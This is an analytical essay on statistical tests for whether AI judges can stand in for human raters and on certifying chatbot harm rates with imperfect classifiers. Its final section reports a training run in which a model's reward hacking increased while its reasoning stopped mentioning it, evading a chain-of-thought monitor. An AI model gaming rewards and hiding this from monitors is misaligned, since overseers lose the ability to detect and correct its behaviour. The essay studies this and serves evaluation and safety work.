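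Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets, ranging from restaurant reviews to skin lesions. With a simple prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and data set. The result depends largely on the allowance, since nearly every model passed on nearly every data set when it was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

Basing this value on the raters' cost is reasonable for a large research project with a fixed budget, but it sets a looser standard for replacing experts. In safety work, developers usually hire experts because mistakes are serious, so the standard may need to be stricter instead. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to choose a different value, and suggest that a model might have to win against more than half of the raters when the stakes are high.

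A more serious problem arises when one label is much more common than the others. On the 100 transcripts above, the judge that never flags anything does worse than each rater only on the 11 transcripts that all three raters flagged. It does better on the four or five that only that rater flagged, and ties on the rest. The judge is therefore behind by only 0.06 to 0.07, and at the allowance for experts it wins against all three raters and passes. With 500 transcripts in the same proportions, it would also pass at the allowance for crowd workers.

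Something similar happened with real data, in a collection of news summaries where people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Only Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave the top score most of the time, passed on that aspect. It passed even though its scores across all aspects had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues see this as a real similarity that correlation misses, but they also propose giving rare labels more weight. Anyone testing a safety judge would need that weighting, because harmful texts are usually rare.

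### The Statistical Turing Test

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) use TOST instead. They calculate alpha for a group of people, replace one person's labels with the model's, and calculate it again. They repeat this for each person and average the resulting alphas. The model passes if this average is equivalent to the all-human group's alpha, and they interpret a pass as meaning that the model is indistinguishable from a person. They call the method a Statistical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation.

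The margin comes from a second group of people who labelled the same items:

margin = (α of group A − α of group B) × fraction

The fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, sets how strict the test is. The margin is based on variation that researchers already tolerate between groups of people. But if the two groups agree equally well, the margin is zero and nothing can pass. If one group is careless, the margin may be wide. As written, the formula gives a negative margin when group B has the higher alpha.

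He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 films that people had rated from 1 to 5, and on 100 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact that crowd workers had rated for truthfulness. As a control, they also replaced each person's labels with random ones. A useful test should reject those. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| | Films | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
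| People per group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin (standard deviation across runs) | 0.025 (0.014) | 0.034 (0.030) |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test for films but failed it for political statements, and the random labels failed both tests. He and colleagues conclude that the model can imitate people's taste in films but not their fact-checking, and that its labels are much closer to human judgement than random labels are.

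The control gives good reason to doubt the political result. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, less than a quarter of the average margin, so the comparison lacked assay sensitivity, meaning the margin could not separate a good rater from noise. The random labels formally failed the test, but with a p-value of 0.092 they came closer to passing than the model did. The control worked better on films, where random labels lowered alpha by 0.035, more than the margin.

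Group size explains much of the problem. In a group of 43 people, each person is in 2/43 of the pairs on average, or about 5%. Removing all the information from one person's labels would therefore lower alpha by about 5% of 0.098, or 0.005. He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, but they do not shrink the margin to match. Their margin reflects the effect of changing a whole group, but the test replaces only one person.

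The model changed alpha by just 0.002 but still failed, probably because the margin had a spread across runs almost as large as its average. When the margin was close to zero, even a perfect substitute would have failed. An average p-value of 0.155 could come from a model that passed easily in most of the ten runs and failed badly in one or two. The failure is therefore weak evidence that models are poor substitutes for human fact-checkers.

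### Bootstrap repetitions are not data

The p-values have another fault. To estimate the uncertainty in alpha, He and colleagues use the bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating alpha for each. The standard deviation of the recalculated values is an estimate of alpha's standard error. But they then put it into the usual formula for comparing two averages:

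standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is that standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recalculated values. The formula divides by the square root of the sample size a second time, and it takes the sample size to be the number of times the computer repeated the calculation, so anyone can make the result more significant by running the program for longer.

Suppose a model lowers alpha by 0.010, the margin is 0.025 and s is 0.10. The items and the labels stay the same throughout:

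| Bootstrap repetitions | "Standard error" | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | below 10⁻¹² |

He and colleagues report that the p-values for films tended to fall as they increased the repetitions from 50 to 500, which they interpret as greater stability. The formula would produce this pattern for any model whose average difference lies inside the margin.

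The formula also errs in the opposite direction, because it treats the two sets of alpha values as independent. They come from the same items and rise and fall together, so the formula exaggerates the uncertainty in their difference. The verdict on films may therefore be correct, but the p-value of 0.004 doesn't establish it. A sound analysis would calculate the difference in alpha within each bootstrap sample and check whether a confidence interval for that difference lies inside the margin. More bootstrap repetitions would then locate the ends of the interval more precisely, but narrowing it would take more items or raters.

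### AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the alternative annotator test, take that approach in AltRA-Test. They also remove a practical obstacle. The earlier tests need the same people to label many of the same items, but crowd workers often label a few items each, and many data sets don't record who gave which label. AltRA-Test needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone:

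1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. For each item, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate alpha for the all-human panels (R_h) and for the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Calculate the margin, 0.1 × (1 − R_h), and add it to the difference R_m − R_h.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if at least 95% of these sums are above zero.

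The margin is a share of human disagreement, so replacing one label in three must not increase disagreement by more than 10%. For panels of k labels, Omar et al. multiply the margin by 3/k, because one label matters less in a larger panel. He et al. do not make this adjustment.

Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that never flags anything easily fails the test. On the 100 transcripts, putting its labels into the panels would lower alpha from 0.60 to 0.24, a drop of 0.36, while the margin allows a drop of only 0.04.

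### Why non-inferiority and not equivalence

AltRA-Test is one-sided. Omar and colleagues reason that a cheap model can be worth using even if it is slightly worse than a person, and that rejecting a model for being better makes no sense. A model that picks up what the raters have in common more reliably than a typical rater does raises alpha, and may fail an equivalence test as a result.

Simulations comparing AltRA-Test with an equivalence test used items with known true labels and gave people and models different rates of random error. With 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the people. The equivalence test with the same margin passed only 3% of those models. Even with a slightly wider margin, a model exactly as accurate as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

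An equivalence test is the better choice when disagreement among raters matters. If researchers want to know how a varied public would judge a chatbot's answers, a model that always sides with the majority overstates consensus, even though it raises alpha. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version for this purpose and suggest testing each group of raters separately.

Omar and colleagues tested each demographic group separately, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them failed in two more groups. Omar and colleagues interpret this as misalignment that pooling hides, much as pooled error figures hide an oximeter's bias. But the models failed only narrowly, and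 with 13 tests even a good model is likely to fail one by chance.

### Which models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 pairs of model and data set. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before it answers, 71 pairs (35%) passed. With the best of up to five ways of prompting each model, 95 (47%) passed.

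The higher figure is less reliable because each model had several chances to pass. If a model lay exactly at the margin and its five results were independent, it would pass at least once about 23% of the time instead of 5%. The true rate is probably lower, since different prompts to the same model on the same items give similar results. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

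The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed at judging the star ratings of restaurant reviews. With the default prompt, none passed at rating how persuasive arguments are or how severe hate speech is. On hate speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered alpha from 0.53 to 0.50. That drop is within the margin of about 0.05, but the estimate is too uncertain to pass, so the result is inconclusive.

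One data set has independent true labels against which to check the test's verdicts. It contains small photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and cats, which people label correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on a task where people mostly agree.

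Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items. In the simulations, the test passed 88% of the better models with 100 items and four possible labels. With yes-or-no labels, which are common in safety work, it passed only 82% of them even with 200 items.

The choice of test also affects the verdict. On nine data sets where both could run, AltRA-Test and the older alternative annotator test (at ε = 0.10) agreed in 68 of 94 cases. They passed similar numbers of models, 44 and 42, so they would have agreed in about half the cases by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement is about 0.44, lower than that among the people in *Chain of Risk*. AltRA-Test passed nine models on irony detection, where the older test passed none, and four on the safety conversations, where the older test passed nine.

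### Does poorer ground truth earn a looser test?

The three tests base their margins on different things:

| Test | Margin | What makes it wider |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | 0.10 to 0.20, chosen by the researcher | More expensive raters |
| Statistical Turing Test | A fraction of the gap between two human groups | Groups that differ more in how well they agree |
| AltRA-Test | 10% of human disagreement | Raters who disagree more |

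In AltRA-Test, the margin is 0.04 when human alpha is 0.6 and 0.08 when it is 0.2. The less the human raters agree with each other, the more a model can lower agreement and still pass. So a developer who hired careless raters or wrote vague instructions would face an easier test.

Omar and colleagues prove a relation that shows how much easier. If the model uses each label as often as people do, replacing one label in three changes alpha by two-thirds of the difference between model–human agreement and human–human agreement. Random labels have no agreement with people beyond chance, so they lower alpha by two-thirds of its value:

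| Human alpha | Margin | Lowest acceptable model–human agreement | Fall in alpha from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.885 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.035 | 0.07 |

Under AltRA-Test, an acceptable model must keep at least 90% of the agreement that people have with one another when human alpha is 0.6, but only 40% when it is 0.2. Below about 0.13, random labels are acceptable. Drug regulators' M1 and M2 rule requires a new treatment to preserve at least half of a known effect. A similar rule for models would be stricter than AltRA-Test whenever human alpha is below about 0.23.

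Omar and colleagues reply that some tasks are subjective, so a fixed margin would require more consistency than people have. They accept that a useless model can pass when people barely agree. In their simulations, random labels never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but passed in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, and advise researchers with a lower alpha to collect better labels first.

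This minimum excludes useless models, but a mediocre one can still pass. Suppose each person guesses on half of the items, which gives a human alpha of 0.25. A model that guesses on 70% of them would have an agreement of 0.15 with people, just above the lowest acceptable value of about 0.14. With enough items, it would probably pass. The simulations that Omar and colleagues used to choose the 10% figure could not have shown this, because none of them paired the least reliable people with an even less reliable model.

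Five of their 20 data sets also fall below the recommended minimum for human agreement, and these account for 39 of the 201 pairs. On one of them, which rates the quality of synthetic speech, human alpha was 0.05 and all seven models passed with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues include these data sets for completeness and warn that a pass there means little. Low human agreement does not guarantee a pass, though. Every model failed at rating persuasiveness, where human alpha was 0.31.

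In their earlier paper, Calderon and colleagues gave the opposite advice, to use a smaller allowance and more items when raters agree poorly. That is the safer rule when nobody knows why the raters disagree. Alpha can be low because thoughtful people differ on a question or because the raters answered carelessly, and only the first justifies a wider margin. A developer testing a safety judge could keep AltRA-Test's procedure but cap the margin at its value for a human alpha of 0.6, or require the judge to keep a fixed share of human agreement.

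The judges in *Chain of Risk* might well pass such a test. For unsafe reasoning, people agreed with one another at 0.62 and with the judges at 0.71. If kappa is close to alpha here, adding a judge to a panel would raise agreement by about 0.06, and the margin would be about 0.04. The judges would then pass if the standard error of the change were below roughly 0.06. Li and colleagues could calculate that standard error from the texts and scores they already have. Passing would show that the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, but not how many of the rare severe harms the judges miss.

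## AI harm judges: certifying a failure rate with an imperfect classifier

The hypothetical classifier that labelled 400 chatbot transcripts passed TOST at ±5 points, but it caught only 32 of the 56 transcripts that the experts found harmful, a sensitivity of 57%. It also flagged 16 of the 344 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 4.7%.

### How misses and false alarms cancel

A classifier's flag rate mixes both kinds of error:

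flag rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × false positive rate

The 24 misses lowered the total and the 16 false alarms raised it, which left a shortfall of only 8 transcripts, or 2 points. But misses come from harmful transcripts and false alarms from harmless ones, so the balance shifts when the harm rate changes. If the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, its total behaves like this:

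| True harm rate | Classifier's flag rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | +4.2 |
| 5% | 7.3% | +2.3 |
| 9.8% | 9.8% | 0 |
| 14% | 12.0% | −2.0 |
| 30% | 20.4% | −9.6 |

If the company cut harm from 14% to 1%, the number of flags would fall by only slightly more than half. If harm doubled to 28%, flags would rise by only about 60%. The classifier's total matches the true total only when the harm rate is 9.8%, so passing TOST on the total is weak evidence that it would be accurate for traffic much safer or more harmful than the sample.

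When harm is rare, false alarms can make up much of the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model catches 90% of it. If the model also wrongly flags 0.1% of the content that doesn't break the rule, about half of its detections are false and the measured rate is nearly double the true one.

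Some researchers still validate a judge by comparing its total number of unsafe verdicts with that of human raters. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o with human raters on 300 answers. The judge called 150 answers unsafe and the raters called 136 unsafe, which the paper describes as closely consistent. The judge could have reached its total by flagging all 136 of the answers the raters called unsafe or none of them.

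*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, gives the full table of judge and human labels for 500 responses. Its judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. The judge flagged 45% of all responses and people flagged 37%, so the judge would fail TOST at ±5 points. It still catches harm far better than the classifier that passed.

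### Two tests, both of which must pass

A safety certificate should therefore limit the two error rates separately. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) propose this for medical tests in *Targeted test evaluation*. Before the study, researchers set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false positive rate. The null hypothesis is that the test fails to meet at least one of these limits. Researchers reject it only if the lower confidence bound for sensitivity is above the minimum and the upper confidence bound for the false positive rate is below the maximum. As in TOST, they can test each limit at the 5% level.

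A requirement on sensitivity alone would be nearly worthless. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to flag a transcript. A low enough threshold catches every harmful transcript, but it also flags most of the harmless ones.

Korevaar and colleagues recommend basing the limits on the consequences of each error, and describe a study of children with sore throats that did this. About 35 in 100 of these children have a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics. The researchers wanted a diagnostic rule to catch at least 85% of the infections, or about 30, while giving antibiotics to no more than 40 children in 100. That allowed 10 unnecessary prescriptions among the 65 children without a bacterial infection, a false positive rate of about 15%. All six rules they tested failed. Only one had estimates that met both limits, and its confidence intervals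 crossed them.

A company could reason the same way. Suppose its chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 2,000. A classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 950 of the harmful conversations, so the reviewers can read at most 1,050 false alarms from the 99,000 harmless ones. This requires a false positive rate of about 1% or less. The company must also be willing to miss 50 harmful conversations a day.

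On the 400 transcripts, the 90% interval for the classifier's sensitivity is about 46% to 68%. The classifier would fail any useful minimum for sensitivity, although the upper bound for its false positive rate is reasonably low, at 6.5%.

### What it costs to show that a judge misses little

Sensitivity depends only on harmful examples, and these may be scarce. The cheapest possible proof is a study in which the judge catches every one. If its true sensitivity were s, it would catch n out of n with probability sⁿ. To rule out a sensitivity of 95% or less at the 5% level, 0.95ⁿ must be below 0.05, which takes 59 examples. Random sampling has to find those examples first:

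| Sensitivity to show | Harmful examples, with no misses | Random transcripts if 1% are harmful | If 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| above 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| above 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

These are minimums, and a good judge would often fail with so few examples. A judge with a true sensitivity of 98% has a 30% chance of catching all 59 harmful examples. To give it about an 80% chance of passing at 95%, the company needs 234 harmful examples and can allow six misses. At a harm rate of 1%, finding that many takes about 23,400 random transcripts.

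Errors in the ground truth also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of transcripts are harmful, and the experts find all of them but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. About half of the transcripts they label harmful are then harmless. A perfect judge would call those harmless, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50%. Getting a second opinion on every transcript the experts label harmful would remove most of this error, and only about 2% of all transcripts would need one.

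### What enriched samples distort

Researchers usually avoid these costs by enriching the sample, which means including more harmful examples than random sampling would find. This can be legitimate, since changing the proportion of harmful examples does not by itself change sensitivity or the false positive rate. It does change overall accuracy and the share of flags that are correct. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, about 95% of flags are correct when half the sample is harmful, but only about 15% are when 1% is harmful. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) deliberately over-represents rare categories, so it reports results for each class instead of overall accuracy and weights its averages to correct for the sampling.

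Enrichment does more damage when the added examples are easier than the real ones. Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf (2025), in *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, point out that medical studies with separately recruited patients often overestimate accuracy, because those patients tend to be more extreme cases. In one of their hypothetical studies, a test's sensitivity is 89% in a sample with many added patients but 82% in the final random sample.

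Harm judges probably have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models recognise explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A test set full of violent threats would make a judge look better than it is at catching dangerous investment advice.

Enrichment can also affect the human labels. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people miss more positive cases when these are rare, and the reverse happens when they are common. Experts may therefore apply a different standard to a set that is half harmful than to ordinary traffic.

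A company can correct for deliberate oversampling if it records how likely each transcript was to be sampled. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, and a keyword search picks out 5,000 suspicious ones that contain 800 of them. Experts label 500 of the suspicious transcripts and 500 of the other 95,000. They would expect about 80 harmful ones in the suspicious group and one in the rest. If the judge catches 76 of the 80 but misses the one in the rest, its raw sensitivity is 76 / 81, or 94%. But each suspicious transcript in the sample represents 10 in the traffic, while each of the others represents 190, so the weighted sensitivity is 760 / 990, or 77%.

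That estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on a single transcript. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) refines this approach by concentrating the labelling on items the model probably got wrong. Such methods save labels when the search finds most of the harm, but measuring how well a judge catches harms that the search misses still takes many labels, however the sample is weighted.

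Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues suggest a safer use for added examples. Researchers recruit a random sample from the start and add cases only for an early check, which they can use to stop the study but not to approve the test. They remove the added cases before the final analysis. A company could use an enriched set to reject bad judges early, then certify the rest on random traffic.

### Certifying the chatbot instead of the judge

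A judge that fails these tests may still be useful for measuring how often a chatbot does harm. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do not require the judge to match the truth. They measure its errors and allow for them. Their null hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is at or above a tolerated level, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to release the model. The test has four steps:

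1. People label a small calibration set, and the judge labels the same items. This gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity, s, and false positive rate, f.
2. The analyst converts the tolerated failure rate, a, into the flag rate that the judge would produce at that level: t = a × s + (1 − a) × f.
3. The analyst lowers this figure to allow for uncertainty. With n items that only the judge labels, and h harmful and g harmless calibration items, the threshold at the 5% level is

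 t − 1.645 × √( t(1 − t)/n + a² s(1 − s)/h + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/g )

4. The model passes if the judge flags less than the threshold.

For example, suppose the company tolerates harm in 20% of answers to a set of deliberately provocative prompts. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, estimated from 100 harmful and 400 harmless items, and it labels 10,000 more answers. A chatbot exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%. The uncertainty has three sources:

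| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judged answers | 0.000017 | 13% |
| Estimate of sensitivity | 0.000036 | 28% |
| Estimate of false positive rate | 0.000076 | 59% |

The total is 0.000129, and its square root is 1.14 percentage points. The threshold is therefore 22.0 − 1.645 × 1.14, or about 20.1%. A flag rate of 20.1% corresponds to a harm rate of about 17.8%, so the chatbot's harm rate has to be a little below the limit.

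Calibration accounts for 87% of the variance. If the judge labelled a million answers instead of 10,000, the threshold would rise only to 20.3%. Doubling the calibration set would raise it to 20.6%.

Comparing the raw flag rate with the tolerated level can be dangerous because the flag rate can understate harm. With the classifier from the 400 transcripts, a chatbot that did harm in 20% of conversations would have a flag rate of only about 15%. Anyone who read that figure as the harm rate would comfortably pass the chatbot.

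### How well the method worked

Feng and colleagues tried the method on three public data sets. Two of them, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain toxic comments. For these, the models under test were small toxicity classifiers, and a failure was a wrong classification. For the third, SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. Larger open models served as judges. In 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the rate of false certification was close to the intended 5%. The method had more power than using human labels alone when the judge was good, and less when it was poor. No practical method matched an ideal version that used the judge's exact error rates.

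The 5% guarantee is approximate because the formula assumes the estimates follow a bell curve. If the judge catches all 10 harmful items in a small calibration set, the formula treats the judge's sensitivity as exactly 100%, although the data are compatible with anything above 74%. Overestimating sensitivity raises the threshold and makes the test easier to pass. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and suggest exact intervals as a remedy.

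They also describe a toxicity classifier that was falsely certified. It was wrong on 41% of comments, above the tolerated 30%. In a calibration set of 25 comments, the judge appeared to have a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 53%. At those rates, the judge would flag 67% of comments if the classifier's error rate were 30%. The judge flagged only 45%, so the classifier passed.

A simple check would have exposed this error. A judge that flags 53% of correct classifications and all wrong ones must flag at least 53% overall, but this one flagged 45%. The implied failure rate is an impossible −17%, so the calibration estimates must have been badly off. An analyst should reject such a result rather than certify the model. Using only human labels is also unsafe when there are so few. In another set of 25, human labelers found only 12% errors, and a test using only those labels would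 have certified the same classifier.

### When experts alone do better

The company could also skip the judge and estimate the failure rate directly from the expert labels. Feng and colleagues show that their method has more power than this when

(s − f)² > [ a² s(1 − s)/R + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

where R is the true failure rate. This assumes a random calibration set and a very large number of judged items. Dividing the left side by the right gives the number of direct expert labels that each calibration label is worth:

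| Judge's sensitivity | Judge's false positive rate | Tolerated failure rate | True failure rate | Value of 100 calibration labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 20% | 15% | 154 direct labels |
| 57% | 4.7% | 20% | 14% | 32 |
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 175 |

The same judge that helps with common failures is nearly useless for rare ones. With a 1% failure rate and a 5% false positive rate, false alarms outnumber real detections by more than five to one, so a small error in estimating the false positive rate causes a large relative error in the estimated failure rate. To beat experts alone at this failure rate, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false positive rate below about 0.45%.

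Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make a similar comparison for estimating a rate rather than testing it. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless items, their correction for the judge's errors beats human labels alone only when between 17% and 83% of items are harmful. The range widens to 6% to 94% if the judge is right 95% of the time, and to 1% to 99% if it is right 99% of the time.

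They then measured seven judges against people's votes in Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Both benchmarks test which answer people prefer, so the results don't show how well current judges would perform on rare harms.

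### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's overall flag rate without estimating its sensitivity or false positive rate. The analyst takes the judge's flag rate on the large set and adds the experts' flag rate minus the judge's on the calibration set. On the 400 calibration transcripts, the experts' flag rate was 2.0 percentage points higher than the judge's. If the judge flags 12.0% of another 10,000 transcripts, the PPI estimate of the failure rate is 14.0%.

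This correction uses the same total that made the classifier look acceptable. Cancellation does no harm here, because the aim is only to estimate the total, and misses and false alarms cancel in the same way in both sets. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which shrinks towards zero if the judge is uninformative. The methods differ in precision for the same 400 expert labels and 10,000 classifier labels:

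| Method | Estimated harm rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 14.0% | 1.73 |
| Correction by sensitivity and false positive rate | 14.0% | 2.64 |
| PPI | 14.0% | 1.61 |
| PPI++ | 14.0% | 1.45 |

Correcting by the two error rates makes using this poor classifier worse than using none, while PPI++ gains as much from it as from about 170 extra expert labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than correcting by the error rates in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. PPI also usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' own test in their experiments. They defend their test because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes, which helps in choosing a better judge.

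Correction by error rates is also better when the calibration set and the new traffic contain different shares of harm. Suppose harm rises to 30% and the classifier flags 20.4%. PPI would still add 2.0 points and give 22.4%. Correction by error rates gives (0.204 − 0.047) / (0.571 − 0.047), or the correct 30%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their method can therefore use an enriched calibration set if the added examples are as difficult to classify as real ones, while ordinary PPI needs a random sample or suitable weights.

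Another way to get more from few human labels is to restrict the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculate these ranges from the calibration data and accept a little bias to reduce random variation. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were few. But a smaller average error does not guarantee a limit on false certification. Feng and colleagues, who tested a simpler version, warn that wrong ranges can make a certificate invalid.

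### Reusing a calibration for another model

Calibration would take much less work if a company could measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can fail because one model's mistakes may be harder to recognise than another's. Fiedler had two judges grade answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large was the judge, sensitivity minus the false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than chance. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

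The same mistake could lead to certifying an unsafe chatbot. Suppose the judge from the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.90 on chatbot A but only 0.60 on chatbot B, whose harmful answers are subtler. If 25% of B's answers are harmful, the judge flags 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 19%, of its answers. This is below the 20.1% threshold calculated for A, so B would pass even though its harm rate is above the tolerated 20%.

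Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's quality on each model before sharing a calibration, and notes that an interval for the difference that contains zero is not enough to justify sharing. For Mistral Large on mathematics questions, the difference in quality between the two models was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.02. This is not statistically significant, but the true difference could still be large. An equivalence test would require the company to show that the error rates differ by less than a margin based on how much an error would shift the final harm estimate.

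### Certify the judge or correct its errors?

Whether a correction is enough depends on what the company does with the labels. A correction fixes the overall failure rate estimate but doesn't identify which transcripts the judge missed. If the company uses the judge to block dangerous answers or alert a reviewer, each miss lets harm through, so the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate must each pass their own test.

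Correction makes more sense if the goal is only to publish a harm rate or decide whether a chatbot is below a limit. It works with judges that could never pass as substitutes for people, and uncertainty about a judge's errors makes it harder for the chatbot to pass. But people must keep labelling. A certified judge seems to avoid this work, but its certificate is valid only while its error rates stay within the certified limits, and new kinds of users, new prompts or a retrained chatbot can change those rates.

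An intermediate option is to trust the judge only when it is confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, a 2026 ICML paper, trains a separate estimator of the judge's confidence and tests whether agreement with people reaches a chosen level. A company could send the less certain cases to human reviewers. But when harm is rare, even a judge that never flags anything has high agreement with people, so this approach would need a separate limit on missed harms.

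If a company uses one classifier for both jobs, a small random sample each month would keep the harm estimate up to date but would be slow to reveal a fall in sensitivity. With 300 transcripts a month and a harm rate of 1%, the experts would find about three harmful ones. Showing that sensitivity is above 95% takes 59 harmful transcripts, even if the classifier misses none of them. Collecting that many would take about 20 months, and the company may have replaced the chatbot by then.

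## Google's 2026 training run: a safety signal that stopped tracking behaviour

A judge's error rates can change when a company retrains its chatbot, and this is most likely when the judge's verdicts are part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may write code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

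When a reasoning model cheats on a task, its written reasoning often mentions the cheating. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore serve as a convenient proxy for whether the model cheated. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends investing in such monitors but warns that the signal may be fragile.

Google has described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the signal deteriorated. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, engineers had accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

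| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 61% fewer |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | 26% more |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

### What the percentages measure

The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's solutions, so as a proxy for hacking, an open mention in the reasoning had a sensitivity of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. Suppose a company had required a sensitivity of at least 80% and tested the signal on 1,000 hacks at the start. The 90% interval would have run from about 87% to 90%, and the signal would have passed comfortably, even though it missed more than a third of hacks by the end of the run.

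The 61% is a fall in the use of the terms, not in the number of openly discussed hacks. Suppose hacks became 26% more common, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end, with openly discussed hacks falling from 89 to 80 and silent ones rising from 11 to 46. For openly discussed hacks to fall by 61%, the total number of hacks would have had to fall by nearly half, which the solutions do not suggest. The model probably also used fewer of the terms when it discussed a hack. Someone who tracked only the terms would have concluded that hacking had more than halved when it had probably increased.

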